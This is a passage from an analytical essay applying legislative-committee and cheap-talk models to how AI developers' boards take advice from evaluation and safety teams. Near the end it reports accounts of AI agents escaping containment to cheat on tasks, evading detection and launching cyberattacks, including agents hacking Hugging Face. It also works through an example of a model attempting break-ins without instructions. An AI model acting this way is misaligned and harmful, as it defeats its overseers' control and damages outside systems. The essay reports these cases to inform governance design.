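| 0.2 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.061 | 0.0225 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None possible | 0.083 | 0 |

These are the most informative reports that the two sides can sustain, but they are not guaranteed. The board might ignore the team, which would then have no reason to report carefully, so the board would be right to ignore it. Crawford and Sobel give a reason for optimism, since under their assumptions both sides would prefer reports with the most categories if they could choose before the team learned the facts.

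Whether a subgroup's advice can be informative depends on the size of the gap relative to the board's uncertainty. In the earlier example, the board is at 4 and the evaluation team is at 7 on a strictness scale from 0 to 10. If the unknown facts could shift the outcome by as much as 10 points, the 3-point gap is equivalent to c = 0.3, and the board can learn nothing from the team's unsupported word. If the board is better informed, and the facts could shift the outcome by only 5 points, the gap is equivalent to c = 0.6. So a disagreement small enough to allow useful advice about a completely unfamiliar system may be too large to allow any about a system the board already partly understands.

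### What "above threshold" tells a board

AI developers often rate a system's risk as either below or above a capability threshold. In the example with a gap of 0.1, "above threshold" corresponds to "dangerous" and covers values of w from 0 to 0.7, while "below threshold" covers only those from 0.7 to 1.

A cautious team's "below threshold" is therefore quite precise. The team would have liked to ask for more protection, so the board can take the team seriously when it doesn't ask. "Above threshold" is much less informative, because the system could be as dangerous as the board had feared or only slightly worse than one the team would have cleared. Gilligan and Krehbiel give a similar example from farm policy. An agriculture committee that wants higher farm incomes has a reason to understate what farmers will earn without help. If it proposes a large subsidy, the chamber can conclude very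 little about those earnings, but if it proposes a small one, the chamber can be fairly confident that farmers will do well anyway.

The categories are reversed for a team that wants less protection than the board, as the builders of a safeguard might. If the team's ideal point were 0.1 below the board's, the split would move to 0.3. "Above threshold" would then be the precise warning, and "below threshold" would cover everything from fairly dangerous systems to harmless ones. To interpret a rating, the board needs to know which way the team leans.

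The vagueness does the most harm when the system is most dangerous. Suppose w is 0. The cautious team reports "above threshold", the board sets p at −0.35, and the outcome is −0.35. This is far less protection than the board wants, and even further from what the team wants. Both would prefer the strictest safeguards, but the team cannot credibly report that this case is worse than the others. If the board always believed a special alarm, the team would also sound it for less dangerous systems, up to a w of 0.275, and the board would soon learn to discount it. Across all values of w, the outcome falls between the two ideal points only 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, some other policy would be better for both the board and the team.

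A developer with a two-value rating can still have an honest evaluation team. Developers have good reasons to set thresholds in advance, and a rule that requires extra safeguards needs a definite trigger. Staff also can't easily distort a rating when its threshold depends on a published test score. They have more discretion when the rating depends on judgement, as it partly does under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

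A board can get more precise advice by appointing people whose aims are closer to its own. In the table, reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the board's expected loss by almost half. But the loss is measured from the board's own ideal point, so if the board wants too little protection for the public, a team that shares its aims will help it get closer to that inadequate level.

### Why the team investigates too little

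The analysis so far has assumed that the team knows w. But the team has to pay k to learn w, and both the team and the board benefit from what it learns. When the gap is 0.1, the team's investigation reduces the board's expected loss by 0.0525, from 0.0833 to 0.0308. The team's expected loss falls by the same amount before counting k, so their combined gain before subtracting k is 0.105.

The team investigates only if k is below its own share of the gain, 0.0525. If k is 0.07, the investigation ought to go ahead, because it would be worth 0.105 to the two sides together. But the team would give up 0.07 to gain 0.0525, so it doesn't investigate, and the board has to guess. The same thing happens whenever k is between 0.0525 and 0.105. Gilligan and Krehbiel call this underspecialisation, and attribute it to the committee bearing the whole burden while the average outcome stays at the chamber's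 ideal point.

A wider preference gap makes the problem worse (see the last column of the table). At a gap of 0.2, the team will pay at most 0.0225. At 0.25, it will pay nothing, because the board wouldn't believe its findings. A board that distrusts its specialists may therefore get little useful advice from them and take this as evidence that its distrust was justified.

The model applies naturally to expensive capability tests such as uplift trials, which need participants, expert graders and weeks of work. Anthropic's staff may skip a trial if it is unlikely to change the risk assessment, and that can be a good reason. In the model, though, a test can also fail to change the decision because the board would discount the result. The two situations could look much the same from inside the team, because in both the staff expect to spend a month on a trial that won't change what the company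 does.

The comparison needs some care because the developer, not the staff, pays for the trial. But an evaluation team usually has a limited budget and a deadline, so a long trial means giving up other tests, and it may also mean arguing with colleagues who want to launch. An executive can reduce these burdens on the team by providing more computing power, a separate budget for slow tests, or a release date that allows for them. If k is 0.07, the board could cover 0.02 of it, which would be enough to persuade the team to investigate, and still have a large net gain.

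An executive can also simply order the test, which a legislative chamber would find harder to do with a committee. But tests vary in quality. In the model, the board can see whether the team investigated, and an investigation always reveals w exactly. In practice, a team can run a trial with too few participants or put too little effort into getting the AI system to perform at its best, and its report may look to an executive much like a report on a careful test. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015) relaxes the all-or-nothing assumption and lets the sender choose how much to learn. This could matter because a team that expects to report only "above" or "below" has little reason to make its measurement more precise than it needs to choose between them.

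### How people behave in the laboratory

Economists can't easily observe how far an adviser's preferences differ from a decision-maker's, but they can set the difference in an experiment. Cai and Wang (2003) did this with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*. A computer picked 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number only to the sender, who sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the true number. Senders earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded the true number by a fixed amount that both players knew. No two people played each other twice, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

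The researchers used gaps of 0.5, 1.2, 2 and 4. In theory, senders should be fully honest at the smallest gap, use two categories at the middle ones, and convey nothing at the largest. The table compares the theoretical correlations with the actual ones. A correlation of 1 means two numbers move together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Gap | True number and message, theory | True number and message, actual | True number and receiver's choice, theory | True number and receiver's choice, actual |
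|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Messages became less informative as the gap grew, which was the main prediction. But at every gap except the smallest, senders revealed more than the theory predicted. Some senders always told the truth, even when it cost them money, and some receivers always believed what they heard. In a session of 31 rounds, the players showed no clear sign of moving towards the predicted behaviour.

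Receivers didn't benefit as much as they could have from these messages. At gaps of 1.2 and 2, their choices tracked the true number slightly less closely than theory predicts, even though the messages were more informative. At a gap of 4, receivers earned an average of 65.8 points, but could have expected 71.6 by always choosing 5. The messages contained useful information, but many receivers took them too literally. When the message was 5, the true number was 1 in 44% of cases and averaged 3.25. A receiver who allowed for the exaggeration could have used the message, but one who took it at face value would have done better to ignore it. Senders earned an average of 36.9 points, compared with 29.5 in theory, so they gained slightly more than the receivers lost.

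These senders had to choose from a list of numbers, which may have made it awkward to be vague. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, tested this by letting some senders type whatever they liked. Their 74 participants played with a hidden number between −100 and 100 and a gap of 40 or 80, equivalent to 0.2 and 0.4 on the scale used above. The typed messages were more informative, with a correlation between the hidden number and the receiver's choice of 0.64, compared with 0.47 for numbers only. Senders received most of the extra earnings from free text.

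The content of the typed messages fits the theory badly. About 72% named a specific number, and only 4% gave a range, the most direct way to report a category. Another 11% said nothing relevant, such as "Rainy days are not fun." Minozzi and Woon conclude that experiments over 25 years support the prediction that wider gaps reduce communication, but give little or no support to the prediction that people report in categories. So the table of splits and losses above is best treated as a guide to the direction of the effect, and a real evaluation team with a gap of 0.25 would probably still give its board some information.

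How much candour to expect from professionals depends partly on why the students were so candid. They may have disliked lying, or they may not have thought through what the other player would conclude. Minozzi and Woon lean towards the second explanation, because a dislike of lying should not depend on whether people write words or numbers. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) offer some further evidence, having found the same excess honesty among Taiwanese participants in a five-number game but behaviour closer to the theory in a simpler three-number game. If people are candid mainly because the strategy is hard to work out, specialists who have briefed the same executives for years may be less candid than students. But scientists, unlike the students, have professional standards and colleagues who would notice a slanted report.

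These experiments also don't test the second problem. The computer gave senders their information for free, so we can't tell from the results whether they would have paid for it.

### A known gap, one scale and reports nobody can check

The model assumes that the board knows exactly how far the team's preferences differ from its own, but a real board may not. If a head of evaluations recommends delay, the board may be unable to tell whether she is more cautious than it is or has seen worse results, so it doesn't know which of her reports to discount. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) reports another experiment, in which two senders with private preferences advised one receiver. The senders exaggerated more and more as the game went on, until communication began to break down. This suggests that the problem could be serious, but competition between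 the senders may have caused some of the exaggeration, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about a single team.

The model also puts every disagreement on one scale. An evaluation team might fully share the board's view of bioweapons risk but disagree with it about how closely to monitor users. Its advice could then be precise on bioweapons even if it were nearly useless on monitoring. A single overall rating would mix the two, so a board might learn more by asking for a separate rating on each subject.

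In the model, the players also meet only once. In practice, an evaluation team reports on one system after another, and the board sometimes finds out later whether a warning was justified. A team that expects to work with the same board next year has a reason to protect its reputation, which should make it more honest than the model implies. This helps less with rare and severe harms, because years may pass without an event that shows who was right.

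The most important assumption is that the board can't verify what the team reports. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theories of communication into those where people can say anything and those where the listener can verify what they say, so they can withhold information but can't lie. An evaluation team's work includes both verifiable and unverifiable information. A board can ask someone to rerun an automated test, and penalties for false reports can discourage lying. It is much harder to check an expert's opinion that a system did badly only because the testers didn't try hard enough to get its best performance. Gilligan and Krehbiel's results apply mainly to these opinions, on which Anthropic increasingly relies.

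## When does it pay to give up the right to amend?

An evaluation team slants its advice because the board can use that advice to choose safeguards the team doesn't want. Gilligan and Krehbiel show that the board can sometimes do better by agreeing to a closed rule, under which it can't amend the team's proposal. The team then has more reason to investigate, and its proposal reveals more of what it found. The drawback for the board is that outcomes are biased towards what the team wants.

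### Why a yes-or-no vote makes proposals more informative

In the earlier example with a preference gap of 0.1, the outcome is the policy (p) plus how harmless the system is (w). The board wants an outcome of 0 and the team wants 0.1. Suppose the default is −0.7 because the old safeguards, which are fairly loose, would carry over.

If the team finds that w is 0.3, the default would give an outcome of −0.4, which is far too little protection for either side. The team proposes −0.2, which gives the outcome it wants, 0.1. The board can work out from this proposal that w is 0.3, and it would prefer a policy of −0.3. But it may not amend the proposal, so it compares an outcome of 0.1 with one of −0.4 and accepts. The team can safely reveal what it knows because the board can't use the information to move the policy away from the team's ideal point.

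This doesn't work for every value of w. The table shows what happens across the whole range.

| How harmless the system is (w) | Team's proposal | Outcome | What the board learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 0.1 − w | 0.1 | The exact value |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | Only the range |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | None that the board accepts | −0.1 to 0.1, from the default | Only the range |
| Above 0.8 | 0.1 − w | 0.1 | The exact value |

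(When w is below 0.1, the team proposes safeguards even stricter than the strictest the board would choose.)

The problem in the middle is that the board can't trust proposals for small changes to the default. If it accepted a slight tightening, such as from −0.7 to −0.6, the team would propose it even when the default already suited the board. The board therefore rejects everything between −0.7 and −0.3, and a team that wants stricter safeguards has to propose a large change. The board is just willing to accept −0.3, because it knows that w is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the outcome will average 0.2 under the proposal and −0.2 under the default.

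Under the closed rule, the board's expected loss is 0.015, about half the 0.031 it loses under an open rule. Under the open rule, the outcome averages 0 and the whole loss comes from uncertainty. Under the closed rule, the outcome averages 0.1, which adds 0.1² = 0.010 to the loss, but the remaining uncertainty adds only 0.005.

Learning w is also worth more to the team under the closed rule (0.078) than under the open rule (0.0525). If the investigation costs 0.07, as in the earlier example, the team investigates only under the closed rule, and the board's expected loss is 0.015 instead of 0.083. If the cost is above 0.078, the team won't investigate under either rule, and the closed rule only hurts the board. An uninformed team can still exploit the loose default by proposing −0.4, which raises the board's expected loss to 0.093.

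### Keeping the promise not to amend

Once the team has proposed −0.2 and the board knows that w is 0.3, the board would gain by breaking its promise and amending the policy. If the team expects this, it will slant its proposals, and the result will be the same as under the open rule.

The United States House of Representatives faced the same temptation, since a majority can change its own rules. Gilligan and Krehbiel describe how it nevertheless came to restrict amendments. From 1883 a simple majority could adopt a "special order" that set the terms of debate for a single bill, and some of these orders banned amendments. Gilligan and Krehbiel believe the House makes such commitments more credible by giving procedural powers to a third party, such as the Speaker or the Rules Committee. They also suggest that restrictive rules were especially useful in the late nineteenth century because the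 economy was changing fast and Congress was passing laws on unfamiliar matters, so members had little idea what a new law would do.

Developers of advanced AI also face unfamiliar decisions, but usually nobody can enforce a chief executive's promise not to amend a safety proposal. For example, OpenAI's leadership could promise to accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's next recommendation without changing it, but the group would have little reason to rely on that promise unless the board enforced it.

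### When the gap is too wide for a closed rule

The next table compares the board's expected losses if the team investigates under every arrangement. Under full delegation, the team chooses the policy itself.

| Preference gap (c) | Open rule | Closed rule | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 0.157 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.083 | 0.040 |

The open and closed rules cross at a gap of about 0.157, and the reason is fairly simple. For gaps between 1/12 and 1/4, the team's advice under an open rule falls into two categories. If the categories were equally wide, the board would lose 1/48. They are unequal, which costs it another c², so its total loss is:

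1/48 + c²

Under the closed rule, the tilt towards the team's ideal point also costs the board c². On top of that, the two middle ranges, where the board can't infer the exact value of w, are together 4c wide. Within them, the outcome is spread evenly over a span of 4c, so they add 4c × (4c)²/12, and the board's total loss is:

c² + 16c³/3

Both totals contain c², so only the other terms matter. The closed rule is better if 16c³/3 is less than 1/48, which means c is less than about 0.157. That is a disagreement of about a point and a half on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, if the unknown facts could shift the outcome by the full 10 points.

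The limit is higher if the team would investigate only under a closed rule. The board's alternative is then an uninformed guess, which gives it a loss of 0.083. The closed rule is better than guessing up to a gap of about 0.2, beyond which the team's proposals are tilted too far from what the board wants.

These figures also depend on the default. With a gap of 0.2, the closed-rule figure holds only for defaults between −0.8 and −0.6.

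### Letting the specialists decide

Full delegation does best in every row of the table. The team sets p at c − w, the outcome is always c, and the board loses exactly c². Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that someone with the right to decide does better by handing the decision to a better-informed agent than by asking the agent for advice, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to the uncertainty. In this example, delegation beats the open rule if c² is less than 1/12, or c is less than about 0.29.

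Delegation has its largest relative advantage over taking advice when the board and its evaluation team nearly agree. As the gap between them, c, shrinks, the loss from relying on advice falls roughly in proportion, to about c/3, while the loss from delegating falls with the square of c. At a gap of 0.01, the board would lose about 0.0033 by taking advice and 0.0001 by delegating. Even a board that trusts its evaluation team almost completely therefore loses much more by keeping the decision than by delegating it.

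Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the person who delegates worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. In the example, the closed rule is worse than full delegation because the board's power to refuse creates the two middle ranges in which the team's proposals are uninformative. But Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, found that a veto beats delegation at any feasible gap if it deters the agent from making low-quality proposals. A product team with a long list of features to launch might well hold back weak proposals only if an executive can refuse them, so the executive should hesitate before giving up that power.

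Delegating based on the table would be unsafe if the board doesn't know the gap. A board that believes the gap is 0.1 expects to lose 0.010 from delegating. If the gap is really 0.4, it loses 0.160, almost twice as much as if it had ignored the team and guessed.

The gap may also depend on facts that only the specialists know. For example, a team might agree with the board about almost every model but disagree sharply about one that threatens its own project. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain that advice can then become more informative and may work better than full delegation. They tested this in an experiment with 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam. A "manager" and a "worker" had to pick one of three projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, both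 wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager's best project was the worker's worst. The manager could either hear the worker's advice and then decide, or remove some of the projects and let the worker choose from the rest.

In rounds where the researchers required delegation, managers restricted workers more as conflict became more likely. They left an average of 2.6 projects on the list when there was a 75% chance that interests were aligned, 1.9 when the chance was 60%, and 1.7 when it was 40%. When managers could choose whether to delegate, they often kept the decision and relied on workers' advice. The advice remained useful because workers almost always told the truth when interests were aligned and distorted it mainly when interests conflicted.

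An AI developer can restrict delegation in a similar way. For example, OpenAI's rule on serious alerts lets staff pause an activity but not release a model. Even if the company has misjudged how cautious those staff are, the worst they can do under this rule is delay the activity unnecessarily.

Irreversible errors are another reason to be careful about giving up the right to amend. The model assumes that an investigation always reveals the truth and that too much protection is as bad as too little. Neither assumption fits a decision to publish an AI model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. If the specialists have misread a test, a board that reviews their decision has some chance of catching the mistake. This review matters more when the specialists want less protection than the board, because they could make an error that is permanent. Specialists who want more protection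 will tend to make errors that the company can correct later by loosening the safeguards.

### Separate reports from two teams

A board may not have to give up the right to amend if it can hear from two sets of specialists. *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) re-examined Gilligan and Krehbiel's theory and found that an open rule, which allows amendments, can be fully efficient when the specialists have opposing biases. A closed rule is always somewhat inefficient in that case.

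Suppose the board adds a second team that wants 0.1 less protection than the board does. Both teams know w and report it at the same time. If the reports match, the board believes them. The cautious team can no longer understate w without the board noticing, because the permissive team's report will be different.

But the board must then decide how to respond to small disagreements, such as when the cautious team reports 0.55 and the permissive team reports 0.6. If the board always believes the cautious team, that team will exaggerate the danger, and if it always believes the permissive team, that team will exaggerate the safety. If it splits the difference, it rewards both for exaggerating.

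To keep both teams honest, the board has to choose a policy that neither would want to provoke. It could set p at −0.35, for instance, as if the system were far more dangerous than either team had reported. This would deter both, but a real board is unlikely to do it. Faced with reports of 0.55 and 0.6, most boards would pick something in between, and the teams would know that. The fully efficient result is therefore possible in theory but relies on rather implausible signalling.

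Krishna and Morgan concluded that when specialists all lean the same way, none of the rules is fully efficient, but the closed rule is more informative than the open rule, and the gain outweighs the harm from the tilt however wide the gap is. This conflicts with the limit of 0.157 above. The game has more than one equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side wants to depart from alone), and the limit comes from the one that Gilligan and Krehbiel analysed. The limit is better used as an illustration of the trade-off than as a number to apply in practice.

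Separate reports from an AI developer's security and research teams are a weaker check than they might appear. Both teams often want more caution than the executives do, so they may exaggerate in the same direction. They also tend to study different questions, so neither is well placed to spot the other's exaggeration.

A better pair might be the evaluation team and the engineers who built a safeguard. The board would ask both how often determined users could get around it. The engineers have some reason to overstate how well it works, and the evaluators may understate it. The board should collect both reports before the teams discuss their answers, or they could agree on a number that suits them both. Even if neither report is fully honest, a large difference between them would show the board where to ask for more evidence.

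### Expertise that improves only one proposal

Gilligan and Krehbiel assume that what the team learns would help the board whatever policy it chooses. Some safety work fits this assumption. If testers discover that a model can write working cyberattacks, that finding is relevant to any set of safeguards. Other work improves only one option. Engineers might spend two months making a particular filter fast and hard to evade, and most of that effort would be wasted if the board chose a different design.

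An open rule can give specialists a stronger incentive to do this second kind of work. Suppose the default would give the board a loss of 0.09, and the team wants a plan that would give the board a loss of 0.04 because it leans towards the team's preferences. Under a closed rule, the board accepts even a basic version of the team's plan, since the loss is smaller than under the default. Under an open rule, the board could replace that version with a basic plan at the board's own ideal point, so the team has to add enough quality to its plan to be worth at least 0.04 to the board.

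The argument for a closed rule is therefore strongest when a team mainly measures a risk. It is weaker when the team designs the safeguards, because a yes-or-no vote could protect mediocre work from competition.

### Evidence from the laboratory and from Congress

The experiment in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* compared the two rules directly. Two committee members advised a legislature, which under the closed rule had to choose between one member's proposal and the status quo.

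As the theory predicts, members with more extreme preferences conveyed less information, and the open rule did better at keeping outcomes from favouring one side. The theory also predicts that the closed rule brings out more information, but when preferences were less extreme, the open rule's advantage outweighed this effect. This is some evidence against the argument above that a closed rule is most attractive when the gap is small. However, the experiment had two committee members, so it doesn't directly test the example of a board and a single evaluation team.

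Ambrus, Sándor and You (2012), in *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation*, looked for the same trade-off in Congress, using 541 votes in the House of Representatives between January 2001 and January 2011. They treated each bill's sponsor as the informed party and measured the gap as the distance between the sponsor's and the majority leader's voting records, scored from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They predicted that the House would use closed rules less often as this gap grew.

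The raw figures support them. The estimated chance of a closed or similarly restrictive rule fell from more than 90% for sponsors who voted like the majority leader to 60% for those whose voting records were 0.45 away. But the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for differences between committees and between Congresses. It was also insignificant when they measured the gap from the Speaker's voting record, and close to zero when they used ratings from an advocacy group.

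Ambrus and colleagues argue that the version without these controls is the right test, because a committee may handle bills from similar sponsors and receive similar rules throughout a Congress. That is possible, but a simpler explanation for the pattern is that majority leaders protect their allies' bills from amendment for political reasons, whether or not the sponsors know anything useful.

The evidence gave more support to a related prediction, that when several committees could handle a bill, the one whose chair is closest to the sponsor takes the lead. This happened in 128 of 175 cases. The result fits the idea that a legislature uses people with similar aims to pass information along, but it doesn't show that closed rules encourage anyone to investigate.

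Neither study gives much support to the claim that a closed rule improves advice enough to justify the tilt.

### What this means for a yes-or-no safety sign-off

Some safety sign-offs offer only two options, to release the model or to hold it back. An executive then has no middle option to choose by amending the proposal, so there is little difference between an open and a closed rule. In *Accept or Reject?*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) model a project that is either good or bad and a specialist who has some evidence about which it is but is biased towards accepting it. If the bias is small and the decision-maker has no information of their own, the decision-maker follows every recommendation, and the result is the same as under delegation. If the bias is so large that the advice conveys nothing, the decision-maker does better to keep the decision.

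A decision-maker who has independent information also does better by taking advice than by delegating. An executive often has such information from lawyers, outside testers or the security team. This is a good reason for the executive to keep the final decision when the choice is simply between releasing and holding.

Garfagnini and colleagues also found that requiring both people to agree is worse than having one advise the other. A specialist whose "yes" takes effect only if someone else also votes "yes" has less reason to be careful. If a company requires signatures from both a product head and a safety head, the product head could rely on the safety head to catch problems, so the two signatures may not bring twice the scrutiny.

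A closed rule becomes useful again when the sign-off covers a whole package of safeguards. Suppose the chief executive, who here takes the board's place, may either release a model with the evaluation team's package or keep the model inside the company. The default is now the strictest policy, 0. A cautious team no longer needs to persuade anyone to tighten the safeguards, because every package it proposes is looser than the default. The chief executive can infer the exact value of w from the proposal whenever w is greater than the gap. The chief executive's expected loss is about 0.009 at a gap of 0.1 and 0.035 at a gap of 0.2, compared with 0.031 and 0.061 under the open rule.

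The expected loss depends heavily on who writes the package. If a team that wants less protection than the chief executive writes it, the expected loss at a gap of 0.2 rises to about 0.088, which is worse than under an open rule. A developer that wants to use yes-or-no sign-offs should therefore have its more cautious specialists draft the package, rather than the team keen to launch.

The chief executive must also be willing to keep the model unreleased after rejecting a package. If the evaluation team expects to be asked for a looser version, it will make its first package stricter than it wants, and the chief executive will learn less from it.

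## What changes if people join a subgroup for what it lets them control?

Gilligan and Krehbiel take a committee's preferences as given and ask how much it will learn and reveal, while Weingast and Marshall ask how its members got there. In their distributive theory, members of Congress seek seats on the committees that control what their voters value most. If people join an AI developer's subgroups for similar reasons, their advice may still be accurate, but the board also has to worry about the subgroups letting each other have what they want.

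### Why legislators trade influence instead of votes

Almost every interest in Congress is a minority, so a legislator who wants something for the voters at home needs other legislators' support. The obvious way to get it is to trade votes. This works well for projects that fit in a single bill, such as a list of dams, because everyone gets their share at once, but it works badly when one side has to wait for its share.

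Suppose a legislator from a farm district votes for a colleague's housing bill in return for a promise to support a farm bill in the spring. When spring comes, the colleague may say that voters in the colleague's district have turned against farm subsidies. Only the colleague knows how those voters feel, so the farm legislator can't tell whether the excuse is honest. No promise could cover every possibility, and the farm bill will probably have changed too. The colleague can say that the promise covered only the original version, and the farm legislator may indeed have added expensive extras once the votes looked safe.

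Reputation gives legislators a reason to keep their promises, since those who break them will find fewer partners. But Weingast and Marshall doubt that this is enough when relevant facts are private and circumstances change unexpectedly. Legislators also leave, and their successors may not feel bound by old promises.

The committee system makes the promise unnecessary, because the farm legislator can block attacks on farm programmes from a seat on the agriculture committee, session after session. The drawback is that if most of the chamber comes to dislike a farm subsidy, its opponents may have to win a majority on the committee before they can change it, and that could take years.

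For this to work, the people who care most about a subject have to end up on its committee. New members of the House list the committees they want, and party leaders try to match them. Asking for a powerful committee is risky, because a member who gets none of their choices usually ends up on one nobody wants, such as the Post Office committee. Of 193 new members in six Congresses of the 1960s and early 1970s, 58.5% got their first choice and 17% got none of their choices. Members got their first choice 94% of the time when that committee had fewer requests than vacancies, but only 31% of the time when it had more than two requests per vacancy. These figures slightly overstate how well the system satisfies people, because new members avoided requesting committees they expected to be crowded.

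Committee members seem to have an advantage in getting grants for their districts. In one programme of grants to cities, officials accepted 11 of the 15 applications from districts with a member on a relevant committee, compared with 38 of 116 from other districts. Those numbers are small, but the pattern was similar across more than 1,600 decisions on water and sewage grants, where officials accepted 29% of applications from districts with a member on a relevant committee and 18% from other districts.

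### Three subgroups that leave each other alone

An AI developer's subgroups could make the same kind of bargain without discussing it. Suppose the security group wants to approve every experiment that uses a model's weights, the research group wants a reserved block of computing power, and the compliance group wants a full written record of every test. Each measure is worth 6 points to the group that wants it. It takes 2 points from each of the other two groups, through delay and extra work, and 4 points from the rest of the company.

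| Measure | Security | Research | Compliance | Rest of the company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of experiments | +6 | −2 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Reserved computing power | −2 | +6 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Record of every test | −2 | −2 | +6 | −4 | −2 |
| All three | +2 | +2 | +2 | −12 | −6 |

If the groups voted on each measure separately, every measure would lose by two to one. If each group decides its own measure and doesn't object to the others, all three go ahead. Every group is then 2 points better off, but the company as a whole is 6 points worse off.

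This happens because people outside the bargain bear most of the losses. If the rest of the company lost only 1 point from each measure, each would be a net gain of 1 point and the company should welcome the arrangement. An executive can't tell the two cases apart by asking the three groups, since all of them are satisfied in both.

The same calculation applies if the groups want exemptions from safety rules. If a research group wants to skip the security review and a product group wants to skip a slow test, each can let the other's exemption pass.

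An executive can cancel such measures, but it matters whether she cancels them one at a time or together. If she cancels only the reserved computing power, the research group loses 6 points and will probably fight hard. The other two groups gain 2 points each, but they may stay quiet because their own measures could be next. If she cancels all three measures together, each group loses only 2 points and the rest of the company gains 12, which is more than enough to compensate the groups.

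### What an AI developer has to share out

Computing power is the closest thing an AI developer has to a dam or a bridge. A chip that runs a safety experiment this week can't also train the next model. Staff positions work in much the same way. Release dates are harder to divide, but an extra week of testing for the evaluation team means the product group loses a week of sales. Researchers need access to models to study them, while the security group has good reasons to limit who has it. The right to publish is especially valuable to researchers who want a reputation outside the company, but publication may seriously harm the company if the findings are embarrassing or would help a competitor.

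The company can take back some kinds of control more easily than others. It can't make a published finding secret again, but an executive could reassign computing power in an afternoon. A subgroup that needs computing power for several years should therefore want control over it rather than a promise of it, which may not last.

OpenAI's Superalignment team had only a promise of computing power. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It committed a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people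 familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team had never come close to receiving the promised fifth.

This promise had the same weaknesses as a traded vote. OpenAI could use it to attract researchers immediately, while the team had to wait up to four years for the computing power. The terms were also vague. According to Fortune's sources, the team never learned whether it would get an equal amount each year or most of it at the end, so a refusal in the first year did not clearly break the promise. And because the promised fifth applied only to computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, it would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more.

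The reports are more than two years old and partly anonymous, so they are weak evidence about how OpenAI divides its computing power today. A cluster of chips reserved for the team and under its control would have been harder for executives to withhold, although they could still have taken it away. But if the team had run out of useful experiments, the chips might have sat idle while another safety team needed them.

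### Risks that cross a boundary

Separate jurisdictions work best when decisions in one have little effect on the others. Decisions about dams and farm subsidies mostly meet this condition, but decisions about the risks from an AI system often don't. A model that is good at breaking into computers is dangerous if a criminal uses it. If it also acts without instructions, it could attack someone even though nobody wanted it to.

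Suppose one subgroup measures how often a model succeeds when it tries to break into an outside system, and another measures how often it tries without being told to. Last year's model succeeded in 25% of its attempts and tried in 2% of its tasks. If the two rates are independent, it would break into a system in 0.5% of its tasks. For this year's model, both rates have doubled, to 50% and 4%, so it would break into a system in 2% of its tasks. If each subgroup alerts the executives only when its own rate triples, neither will alert them, even though the risk has quadrupled.

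The subgroups may also underestimate what a safeguard is worth. Halving the number of attempts would have prevented 25 break-ins per 10,000 tasks with the old model but would prevent 100 with the new one. The subgroup that studies attempts cannot know this unless someone tells it the success rate.

Recent incidents have combined these risks. In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and launched coordinated cyberattacks. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Neither Bengio nor Benton blames how the companies divided work between teams. But a cyber team that considered only criminal users and an autonomy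 team that considered only harmless office tasks could both have missed this kind of attack.

One remedy is to redraw the boundaries between subgroups. Weingast and Marshall note that bargains are more secure between members of the same committee, because a single bill can contain both sides of the bargain. City members who wanted food stamps benefited from sitting on the Agriculture Committee alongside members who wanted farm subsidies. An AI developer could similarly make one subgroup responsible for both cyber capability and autonomy, so that a single report has to cover the combination. But the developer can't keep combining responsibilities indefinitely, because a subgroup responsible for everything would lose the specialisation that made it useful.

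Another remedy is a body that reviews work across subgroups, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members lead different parts of the company. It will help only if members are willing to question each other's areas, even though they can expect colleagues to question theirs in return.

### Are committees full of people with unusual preferences?

Delegating to a subgroup is less risky for a board if the subgroup's members want roughly what the board wants. Political scientists have studied for decades whether legislative committees are "preference outliers", meaning their members want something markedly different from what the full chamber wants.

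Weingast and Marshall presented apparently strong evidence that the views of congressional committee members differ from those of other members. They used interest groups' ratings, which score members of Congress from 0 to 100 based on their votes. In 1978, members of the House Armed Services Committee averaged 76.8 on a rating of support for a strong national defence, compared with 59.1 for other members. The reported t-statistic, which is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error (a measure of how much the difference could vary by chance), was 17.87. Researchers usually treat anything above about 2 as significant.

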